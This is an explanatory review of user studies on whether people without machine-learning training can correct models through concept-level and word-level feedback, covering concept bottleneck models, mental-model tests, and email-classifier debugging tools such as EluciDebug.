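# Can non-experts steer AI models by giving feedback on concepts? What the user studies show

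## What concept-level feedback is and how studies test it

Concept-level feedback corrects a machine-learning model by changing which properties it uses to reach its answers. A concept here is any property that a person can name and that a model uses or could use, such as a striped chest on a bird or a bone spur in an X-ray. Human feedback more often takes the form of instance labels, each of which gives the correct answer for one example. Researchers study concept-level feedback partly because it might let people with no training in machine learning correct a model themselves.

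Most of the models in these studies are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A standard test case sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the pictures by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another, which let them decide which birds appeared where. The training set is lopsided on purpose, as the counts in *SwordBench* (2026), a later paper that uses the same images, show:

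| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A model that used only the background would classify the bird correctly in 95% of these pictures. A pattern like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model on the set, it reached 97.3% accuracy on new pictures mixed in the same proportions, but only 60.0% on the group where it did worst. The second figure is called worst-group accuracy, and it is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for the four cells in the table. The rare groups are so small that a model could misclassify 40% of the waterbirds on land and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

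### One correction in four forms

Suppose someone notices that the model has classified a sparrow in front of a lake as a waterbird. The most familiar remedy is to give the picture an instance label, "landbird". But the model that Sagawa and colleagues trained already classified every training picture correctly, including the rare ones, so confirming those labels would add nothing. The person would instead have to find many new pictures of landbirds on water, or go through the old ones and note which contain water. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) argues that such methods need extra annotation on a scale comparable to the original training data.

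A second remedy is to change the weight of a feature, one of the model's basic inputs. In a text classifier, the features are usually words. If the classifier read birdwatchers' notes, the person could find "lake" among the influential words and lower its weight, much as users of the email sorter EluciDebug do. In a photograph, the features are pixels, so the person would have to mark the watery region as irrelevant, and a marked region is ambiguous. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a highlighted red sports car, where the model may depend on the car, on its being a sports car, or on the colour.

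Changing a concept removes the ambiguity, but it usually takes a model designed for the purpose. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models that work in two stages. The first stage, g, turns the image x into a list of predicted concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second stage, f, computes the answer from that list alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In their bird model the second stage is a single layer of weights. An invented version for the lake picture might be:

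waterbird score = 2 × (webbed feet) + 3 × (water background) − 1

Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "waterbird". The sparrow scores 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the model wrongly answers "waterbird". The person could make an intervention, which means changing a predicted concept value for one input and having the model recompute its answer. Setting "water background" to 0 changes the score to −1 and the answer to "landbird", but only for this picture. The person could instead prune the concept, which means setting its weight to 0 so that the model stops using it for every picture.

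Pruning is the better repair here because the picture does contain water, so the intervention enters a false value. Interventions are better suited to cases where the model has misrecognised a concept. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector reports dots on unmarked skin, and the user corrects the value from 1 to 0. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, separating errors in recognising concepts from errors in what the model concludes from them. An overseer who cannot tell which error has occurred may well try to fix the wrong one.

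The last form of feedback is a sentence. In Clarify, a person writes that the model goes wrong because of the "water background", and software uses that phrase to change how the model is trained.

### From painted pixels to named concepts

The practice of letting ordinary users correct a model in quick rounds predates the interest in concepts. According to Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, Fails and Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to research on human-computer interaction. Their paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), presented Crayons, a tool in which a person paints a few pixels of an image as, say, skin or background, looks at how the classifier sorts the rest, and paints again where it went wrong. Users give only instance labels, one per painted pixel. On a page reproduced in Knox's slides for an MIT course, *Interactive Machine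 Learning*, Fails and Olsen explain that the prototype had more than 150 features per pixel and that they were trying to insulate users from them.

Users wanted to do more than label examples. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many types. Researchers working on text classifiers then studied the simplest type, corrections to individual words.

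*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test whether an image network uses a concept. The user defines the concept by collecting examples, such as photographs of striped things. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations on those photographs from its activations on random ones. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, v, represents "striped". If h is the network's score for "zebra", the slope of h along that direction, ∇h · v, measures how much stripes raise that score.

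The method can show that a model depends on a concept, but it offers no way to change that dependence. When Kim and colleagues tried it on a model that grades diabetic eye disease, the doctor they consulted saw that the model gave too much importance to one sign at the mild grade, and said she would like to tell it to de-emphasise that sign. Concept bottleneck models, which appeared three years later, allowed roughly that kind of correction.

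### The loop

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies of people correcting language-processing models and found three common steps: explanation, feedback and update. To know whether the person is really steering the model, researchers also have to check what the person understood and whether the outcome improved.

1. The system displays its reasons, either for one answer or for the model as a whole.
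2. The person forms a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, and uses it to predict what the system will do.
3. The person gives feedback, in any of the forms above.
4. The system changes the model.
5. The researchers measure the result. In many designs the person also sees the changed model and begins again.

Any step in the loop can fail even when the others work. A person may understand the model but have no way to express a correction, or may give an excellent correction that the software applies badly. On the second step, Teso and colleagues distinguish a structural mental model, which covers how the system works inside, from a functional one, which covers how to work with it. They think a functional model is often enough for interaction.

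Step four varies the most. In the 15 surveyed studies, the software either adjusted the model's parameters directly, altered the training data and retrained, or altered the training process itself. All of these change the model permanently. A standard intervention on a concept bottleneck model corrects only one answer, and the system then discards it, as Steinmann and colleagues complain. They added a memory that stores each intervention and reapplies it when a sufficiently similar input arrives. Feedback on the concept itself applies to every input that has the concept. This is its main attraction, but it also means that a mistaken correction does damage everywhere the concept occurs.

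In four of the 15 studies, a program supplied the feedback and no person took part. Koh and colleagues also simulated the human corrections when they tested interventions, and recent work still does this. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, rose from 81.74% to 87.06% after interventions generated automatically from concept labels. Such results show how a model responds to reliable corrections, but not whether a person would notice the error, pick the right concept or stay attentive through a hundred pictures.

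Other studies collect feedback from real people but don't actually update a model. Stumpf's paper mock-ups, for example, showed what people want to tell a classifier, but no classifier changed during the session. This design is reasonable for studying step three, but it cannot show that the feedback would have helped.

### Two kinds of non-expert

A non-expert overseer is a person without machine-learning training who checks and corrects a model. This person may or may not know the task. The doctor in the eye-disease example knew it very well, and Amershi and colleagues note that the potential users of machine learning are often experts in their own field. A crowd worker sorting birds may know neither machine learning nor birds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists jaegers and gadwalls in the waterbird class, and many people could not identify either, though they could still see that a lake is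 not part of a bird.

Most research on concept-level feedback tests people without training in machine learning or language processing on tasks they can do, partly because researchers choose tasks to suit them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that researchers favour text classification because lay participants can easily follow the explanations and respond to them. They consider some text tasks, such as spotting deceptive reviews, unsuitable for this kind of debugging because lay people are generally bad at them. Some studies instead recruit people with technical training. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni name two, whose results are weak evidence about people without that training.

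The selection matters for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In the paper's experimental design, known as sandwiching, the non-experts understand what the task is but lack skills or knowledge needed to do it, so they are non-experts in the second sense, whatever they know about machine learning.

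An older definition covers only how to make good use of limited human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares it with the newer one and adds that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Concept-level feedback could meet the older definition simply by saving effort. To meet the newer one, it would have to work when the overseer cannot check the answer, so judging a reason would have to be easier than judging the result. That is plainly true in the lake example, but it is much less clear for a legal argument or a medical recommendation.

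### What each measure can show

The most direct measure is the change in the model. For the birds this would be worst-group accuracy. Studies of text classifiers often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 20 of 100 pictures show waterbirds and a model labels ten pictures "waterbird", nine of them correctly, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 9/20 = 0.45, and its F1 is 0.6. Its accuracy is 88%, even though it misses 11 of the 20 waterbirds.

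A rise in either score may have a cause other than the person's feedback. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, compares small training sets drawn at random from the bird pictures, with no human feedback to the model. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% when the draws included a larger share of the rare combinations (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), compared with 52.3% for ordinary random draws. A study of overseers therefore needs a comparison group, such as people who spend the same time labelling examples.

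Team accuracy is the share of cases in which a person who has the model's help gives the right final answer. It is meaningful only when compared with the person's accuracy alone and the model's accuracy alone, and Bowman and colleagues report all three. Their participants could question the model but not change it, so any gain came from using the same model better. Because team accuracy can rise without any change to the model, it is a poor measure of steering, though it is the natural measure of oversight.

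To account for the time feedback takes, researchers either give two groups equal time and compare the resulting models, or measure how long each method takes to reach the same improvement. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found studies of both kinds, but none that counted everything the process requires, including the computing time for producing explanations and retraining.

Trust ratings measure people's attitude toward a system. They are easy to collect but often hard to interpret, because lower trust is the right response to a bad model. In one experiment that the survey cites, giving feedback reduced people's trust in the system whether or not the system had improved.

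Mental-model tests ask people what a system relies on, or what it will do next, and compare their answers with the truth. Researchers rarely know the truth for large networks, so Kim and colleagues trained networks for which they could check it. They used pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them. Fifty workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the importance of the picture and the caption using saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels that mattered most to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

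## How well people come to understand the model

Kim's crowd workers had to say what a network relied on. Researchers also test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new input, or to say when it will be wrong. A person can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and can sometimes do well without understanding the model.

### Why a correct prediction can be a guess

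In a typical prediction test, participants study some inputs together with the model's outputs and explanations. They then predict its outputs for new inputs, usually without explanations, since an explanation can reveal the answer. If the model chooses between two classes, someone who knows nothing about it will be right half the time by guessing, and someone who is good at the task will do better. Suppose a model classifies 90% of bird pictures correctly and a birdwatcher classifies all of them correctly. The birdwatcher can predict the model's output 90% of the time just by naming the bird, without knowing whether the model relies on the bird's beak or the lake behind it. The other 10% are the model's errors, which an overseer most needs to foresee.

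Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that people do badly. Their models sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage about 60%. The 173 participants, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, first guessed the model's answer for a review. They then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in that answer, and watched the confidence change as they typed. Most groups also saw the words that influenced the model's answer, but only in the training rounds.

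No explanation improved the predictions significantly, and average accuracy across the seven groups ranged from 53% to 61%. The groups did differ on the editing task. One of the models was BERT, a neural language model. Participants who had never seen an explanation of it flipped its answer on 12.4% of the test reviews. Those who had trained with highlighted words and a list of the 20 words most typical of each class flipped 31.6%, although they predicted BERT's answers no better than the first group (55.7% against 57.1%). They had apparently learned which words move the model toward each answer, but not how all the words in a review combine to produce one. This partial knowledge may well be enough for someone who wants to correct a model rather than predict its answers.

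### Fifteen minutes of instruction

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues asked whether people control a system better once they know how it works. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that plays music similar to an artist the user names. Users could rate songs, say what was wrong with one ("too mellow"), or tell a station to prefer or avoid a description such as "garage rock". The last option is concept-level feedback because it applies to every song the station chooses afterwards.

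The 62 participants were between 18 and 35, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. All had a 15-minute tutorial on AuPair's controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how the system works, including how it determines that two artists are similar and where its descriptive words come from. Everyone then used AuPair freely until a final session on the fifth day.

On the first and last days the participants took a quiz of six questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and offered four actions to choose from. To separate knowledge from luck, the researchers also asked how many of the options the participant could rule out, and they weighted the answers accordingly:

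score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Each of the six answers is scored by multiplying correctness (+1 or −1) by confidence (1 to 4), so total scores range from −24 to +24. A correct answer earns one point from someone who says they are guessing and four from someone who is certain. A person who guessed at random throughout, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time, would average 6 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −3 at the lowest confidence and −12 at the highest.

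The group with the extra instruction scored significantly higher on both days, with or without the confidence weighting. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so several days of use did little to teach the other group how the system worked. Yet that group's rating of its own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost matching the 5.3 of the group that understood more. An overseer's reported understanding of a model may therefore reflect familiarity with it rather than knowledge of how it works.

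The evidence that understanding the system gave people control is much weaker. Neither the extra instruction nor the final quiz score predicted how satisfied people were with their playlists. People whose scores improved more over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The relation between improvement and satisfaction just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

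Kulesza and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that sounder mental models led to better corrections. They doubt the reverse explanation, that making corrections taught people how the system worked, because the number of corrections correlated with improvement only in the group with the extra instruction. A more basic problem is that musical taste has no right answer, so the researchers had to rely on people's opinions of their own playlists. Some participants were unhappy because the library lacked the music they wanted.

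### Soundness and completeness

A human tutor gave the explanations in that experiment. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied what a system's own explanations should contain. They distinguished soundness, the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the model, from completeness, the extent to which the explanation covers the whole model. For example, the invented bird model adds 2 for webbed feet and 3 for a water background, then subtracts 1. "Water adds 3" is sound but incomplete. "The model outputs 'waterbird' only when the background is water" is unsound, because webbed feet alone also give a positive score. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) instead define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour,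 which is closer to soundness here.

The 2013 study had 17 participants, none with a background in computer science. Each listened to up to eight songs from a new recommender, with explanations on paper, and said after each song why they thought the system had picked it. The recommender took artists from listeners with similar taste and then ran the artists' songs through 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests on properties such as loudness and tempo. The researchers prepared four versions of the explanation:

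| Soundness | Completeness | Account of why the system chose the song | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that approximates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Low | High | A single test, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process |

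Everyone also had a sheet listing all the song properties the system used. The researchers counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers had expected the medium version to strike the best balance, but most of the participants who used it scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores, including the best at 8.4, came from participants who used the version high in both qualities. Completeness seems to have mattered more. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named more of the properties the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3).

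Soundness had both benefits and drawbacks. People with the real trees studied those sheets closely, looked less often at the chart of the whole process, and voiced about twice as many questions and doubts. Those who had the trees and little else finished with some of the worst scores. But the three lowest trust ratings came from people who used the single-test version, one of whom complained that the sheet kept coming back to loudness. With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at most, and nobody in the study could correct the recommender.

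The hotel review result is consistent with this. The list of typical words that helped people so much came from a simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, so it was not strictly true of BERT, but it described BERT's behaviour as a whole. The email sorter EluciDebug was designed to give explanations that were both accurate and complete, and its users scored 52% higher on a mental-model test than a comparison group.

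More complete explanations take longer to read. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that people who received a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who received a summary. But when people could open the detail step by step, they took in more of it and reported about the same mental load as the summary readers. People still preferred the summaries because they were comfortable to use.

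At some point, every participant in all four of Kulesza's groups thought the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the sheet in front of them listed everything it used. An overseer who made the same mistake could spend time trying to correct a concept that the model doesn't contain.

### How many concepts people can handle

A complete explanation of a concept bottleneck model would list every concept, and the bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested much shorter lists on 125 Mechanical Turk workers. On average, the workers rated their machine learning experience midway between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

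Each person saw ten pictures. Three groups also saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent while the software added up the scores for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw no concepts, only examples of pictures that the model assigned to each class.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
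|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The last row's three figures for concept lists are not good evidence of understanding, even though guessing among four classes would give only 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated them from the concepts people had marked, by taking the class with the highest resulting score. They also used only pictures for which correct marks would lead to the model's actual output. People did not have to work out the class themselves, so the errors came from misjudging what was in the picture.

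Even with only eight concepts to check, people missed more than a quarter of those present. This matters for correcting concepts by hand, because an overseer who misses a concept could replace a correct value with a false one. People may be able to handle even fewer concepts when they have to combine them into a prediction themselves. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on house-price models in which participants could predict the output of a model with two features but not one with eight.

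The paper bases its advice to use no more than 32 concepts mainly on participants' preferences. The researchers showed participants how closely explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and asked which they preferred. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts, so 32 seems to be the most people will tolerate rather than a number they handle well. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking all 112 bird concepts would take about two minutes and 40 seconds per picture. People who correct concepts one picture at a time also make fewer corrections as a session goes on.

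A short list of concepts may also be unsound in a way no participant could detect. To connect a model's outputs with concepts, researchers need a collection of images already labelled with concepts, and the choice of collection changes the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this by applying the same method to the same model with different collections. With one collection, the main concepts behind the class "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With another, they were a plaything and a road.

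Software can also find concepts without labels, by grouping image patches that a network treats alike. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, a tool for browsing such groups, and tested it on ten people they describe as non-experts. Nine were graduate students in computer science and the tenth was an analyst at a data company. They were new to concept-based explanations and had no expertise in deep learning, but they don't represent the general public well.

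Most participants rated the tool as easy to use, and a couple noticed that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. Participants got stuck on other concepts because nobody could name a theme that the grouped patches shared. Some also asked why the model had misclassified a picture whose concepts all seemed to favour the right class, which the tool could not explain. The researchers collected ratings and comments but did not measure anyone's understanding, so the study is better evidence of whether people liked the tool than of what they learned from it.

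### Confirming a fault and discovering one

In the lake example, the person had already noticed that the model was relying on the water. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not know what to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared these two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some image models to rely on signals planted in the training pictures, such as a text tag, and trained normal models that ignored those signals. They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so the group was more technical than most overseers would be.

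Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and the others did not. Different people saw highlighted pixels, concept scores from the method of Kim and colleagues, the training pictures that most influenced the model, or no explanation at all. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
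|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the faulty model below the midpoint. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating to 3, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. A rating of 3 means people were undecided, which would not keep a faulty model out of use.

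Users need to suspect a fault to find it with concept scores, because they choose which concepts to test. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a model that estimated a child's stage of growth from hand X-rays but had learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the image. Testing for the tag exposed the fault. When they tested only the bones and joints a radiologist would look at, a statistical test could not distinguish the scores from those of a normal model. They could not detect a blur planted in the background even when they tested for it directly.

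Highlighted pixels often marked the tag even in models that did not use it, so a suspicious overseer could wrongly conclude that a model relied on the tag and then try to correct a fault it didn't have.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods do this. Such a score could show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but only a study with people can show whether someone who isn't looking for it would notice it.

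Concept bottleneck models make discovery easier in one respect, because an overseer can read "water background" in a list of concepts instead of having to think of it. This only helps with concepts that the designers put in the list.

### Knowing when the model will fail

An overseer who cannot explain a model's errors might still learn when to expect them. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found that people who won more often at a word-guessing game with an AI partner also estimated the AI's abilities more accurately, though it is unclear which led to the other.

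Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a test in which participants lost points when their expectations were wrong. The 45 participants, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, listened to short French passages and read a machine translation of each sentence. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation before a separate AI system used the translation to answer a question about the passage. In 11 of the 16 passages, an error in the machine translation would lead the system to a wrong answer unless the participant replaced the sentence.

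A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced, and a wrong answer lost six. In a four-sentence passage, someone who replaced only the faulty sentence scored nine points, while someone who replaced all four scored zero despite answering correctly. The score therefore rewarded people for knowing where the translation was likely to be wrong, whereas accuracy alone could also reward replacing every sentence.

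Fifteen people saw only the translation, 15 also saw a transcript of the French, and 15 saw highlights on likely errors:

| Display | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| With transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| With highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Of the three displays, the highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, so measuring accuracy alone would have made them look best. According to Han and colleagues, people often replaced whatever was highlighted, which fixed more errors but also wasted points on harmless sentences.

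The transcripts' small lead comes entirely from people with intermediate French, who averaged 56.7 with transcripts and 30.0 without. Fluent speakers did worse with transcripts, possibly because they listened less carefully. These comparisons are based on four to seven people each. Over the session, intermediate and fluent speakers got better at choosing which sentences to replace. People with only basic French did not, and tended to replace more sentences as they went along.

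The highlights were also better than an overseer could expect in practice, because the software that made them had access to a correct English version of each passage. Anyone who had that version would not need the machine translation.

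## Correcting a text classifier through its words

An overseer who understands why a model went wrong still has to express the correction in a form the software can use. Much of the early research on this step involved programs that sort email, because simple email classifiers base their decisions on words that anyone can read. The models in these studies, from 2007 to 2015, were tiny by current standards, so researchers could eventually show people every word a model used and let them change any of it.

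### The advice people give when nothing restricts them

The 2007 experiment with paper mock-ups, which Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues describe in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, let participants give whatever feedback they liked. The 13 participants were students without a computer science background. They received publicly available emails from an employee of the energy company Enron, which two algorithms had already sorted into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Using pens and printouts, they checked each email's folder, corrected it if necessary and explained how to improve the sorting.

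Each printout explained the choice of folder in one of three ways. Some stated a rule, such as putting everything from a certain sender in Resume. Others listed the words that counted most for the folder and the words that counted against it. The rest showed a similar message from the same folder. Participants understood the rules best. They also coped well with the words that counted for a folder, but no one commented positively on the words that counted against it. Only four of the 13 could use the similar messages to work out where the program would put a new one.

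The researchers then classified 331 suggestions and complaints. (The figure of about 500 pieces of feedback that Amershi and colleagues give seems to include praise and signs of understanding or confusion.)

| Kind of advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Change a word's importance | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
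| Process the text differently | 10% | Treat different forms of a word as the same word |
| Combine words | 5% | Treat "w-2 form" as one item |
| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other | 16% | Let rules include the word "not" |

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two algorithms could use 27% of this advice without major changes. These suggestions concerned words, their importance and their combinations, and required only a knowledge of English, which software could acquire from large collections of text. Another 24% consisted of similar suggestions that also required common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a likely word in a job application. Using the rest would require further research. The researchers based these estimates on their own judgement of the algorithms of the time and did not test whether the advice would have improved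 the sorting.

Some of the feedback would not have improved the classifier. Participants disagreed with the program about 28% of the messages, and they were wrong about 6%, judged by the employee's own filing. Other complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One participant objected that the program had relied on the single word "points", but the classifier had used every word in the message. The explanation showed only the most important words that the two similar messages shared. Software that acted on this complaint would have changed the classifier, although the flaw was in the explanation.

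### Corrections that made the model worse

A year later, the same group let people correct a working classifier. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* reports an experiment by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues with 43 students, again without computer science backgrounds. The logs of only 30 survived. The program began with ten sorted messages in each of five folders. As they went through 50 new messages, participants could change a message's folder, add or delete keywords, and increase a keyword's weight.

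The software applied the keywords indirectly, by finding the ten unsorted messages that most clearly matched one folder's keywords and adding them to the training data as examples of that folder. A keyword could therefore change the model through messages the person had never read.

The researchers compared each participant's model with one trained only on that person's folder choices to measure the keywords' effect. The keywords improved accuracy for 60% of participants, by as much as 45%, but reduced it by 47% in the worst case. Participants who spent longer on each message tended to finish with more accurate models.

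The classifier was also unstable regardless of the feedback it received. When the researchers added correctly sorted messages one at a time to one participant's training set, accuracy dropped sharply at the 51st. The model had recognised many emails about computer systems, but after that message it recognised almost none. Participants saw this instability because the program marked a message in red whenever its predicted folder changed. Twelve complained that a small correction could change the predicted folders for most of the inbox, and 16 complained that their corrections had too little effect.

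In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) tried a different task with 74 people who had no machine learning experience. Their program, AutoCoder, labelled passages of a research transcript by whether the speaker was looking for information, had gained some or had lost some. Participants could correct a label and highlight the words or punctuation that justified the correction. The researchers then trained one model on the corrected labels and another on those labels plus the highlighted text.

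Each person used two of the four versions of AutoCoder. In the version that showed how confident the model was and how often it used each label, the reasons raised the F1 score by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% fall to a 204% rise. In the other three versions, the reasons made no significant difference overall, and many of them lowered the score. The evidence for a gain is modest because only one of the four versions showed a significant one (p < 0.02).

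One of the unsuccessful versions had everything in the successful one, plus two displays about the model's logic. These showed how the absence of a word affected a label and how many passages each rule might affect. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that so many displays may have confused people into giving harmful corrections. In the music recommender study, people with more complete explanations understood the system better, but the AutoCoder result suggests that more information does not always lead to better corrections.

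Even a helpful display could influence people in unintended ways. After seeing the chart of how often the model used each label, one participant wanted to make the labels equally common and thought this had affected some of their choices. Nothing in the transcript gave a reason to expect equal numbers.

### Where people get stuck

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed account of these difficulties. Twenty-two students without a computer science background worked in pairs, so that the partners would explain their reasoning to each other. Each pair had 40 minutes to sort a shared inbox of 50 Enron messages into five folders and to improve the program's sorting as they went.

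Users could ask the program why it had not put a message in a particular folder. The program then showed a row of bars, one for each of about 6,000 words, placed between "Required" and "Forbidden". Dragging a bar changed the word's weight, and the program immediately re-sorted the whole inbox.

Each pair ran into difficulty 29 times on average while filing about 16 messages. In 40% of cases, they did not know which word to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and rejected each because it could appear in other kinds of message. In another 28%, people could not work out how a change would affect, or had affected, the program's other predictions. Only 12% of the difficulties were about which way or how far to drag a bar. People had as much trouble at the end of the session as at the beginning, so 40 minutes of practice apparently did not help.

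When participants asked for information, they most often wanted specific advice on how to fix the model, such as which words to change and by how much. The program could not easily provide this. Software can calculate a change that would move the current message to the right folder, but many changes would do that, and the calculation does not show which would also improve the sorting of future mail.

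The study also explains how a correct statement about a word can make a classifier worse. Suppose someone works on one folder at a time and starts with Systems, where words like "Windows" and "McAfee" are easy to spot. The model soon has many Systems messages to learn from but only a few from the other folders. It therefore learns a very narrow definition of each of those folders, and a new message must match that definition closely to be put there. If the person then corrects a word for one of the smaller folders, its definition can become even narrower, and the model sends nearly the whole inbox to Systems. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging* calls this the popularity effect. People who worked on one folder at a time ran into it repeatedly.

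The researchers could not measure accuracy objectively because the students did not know the Enron employees' business and had to decide for themselves where messages belonged. The students rated their own success at a median of three out of five. The paper cites a later experiment by the same group on a less subjective task, in which people who gave feedback on words were significantly more accurate than people who labelled examples.

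### How EluciDebug turns a dragged bar into a probability

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter designed with many of these problems in mind. Its explanations had to be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user, so the word list started with ten words instead of thousands. Users made corrections on the same chart that explained the model, and could undo any number of them. The program had to act on every correction and show its effect, even if that was only a small rise in the model's confidence about one message.

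EluciDebug sorts messages with naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For each folder c, it calculates a score for the message d:

score(c) = Pr(c) × product over the words of Pr(w | c)^f

Pr(c) is the share of the sorted messages that are in folder c. Pr(w | c) is the probability of the word w in that folder, and f is the number of times the word occurs in the message. The folder with the highest score wins, and dividing each score by the total for all folders gives the model's confidence. The probability of a word comes from counting:

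Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the messages already in the folder. The sums run over all the words the model uses. The smoothing term p adds imaginary occurrences to the real ones. It is usually 1, so a word that has never appeared in a folder doesn't reduce the folder's whole score to zero.

EluciDebug also uses p to record corrections. Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 40 times in the hockey folder, and "goal" accounts for 4 of those occurrences. With p = 1 for every word, the probability of "goal" is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40) = 0.10. The user thinks the word should count for more and drags its hockey bar upwards, which raises its p from 1 to 6. The probability becomes (6 + 4)/(15 + 40) = 0.18, as if "goal" had occurred five more times in the hockey folder.

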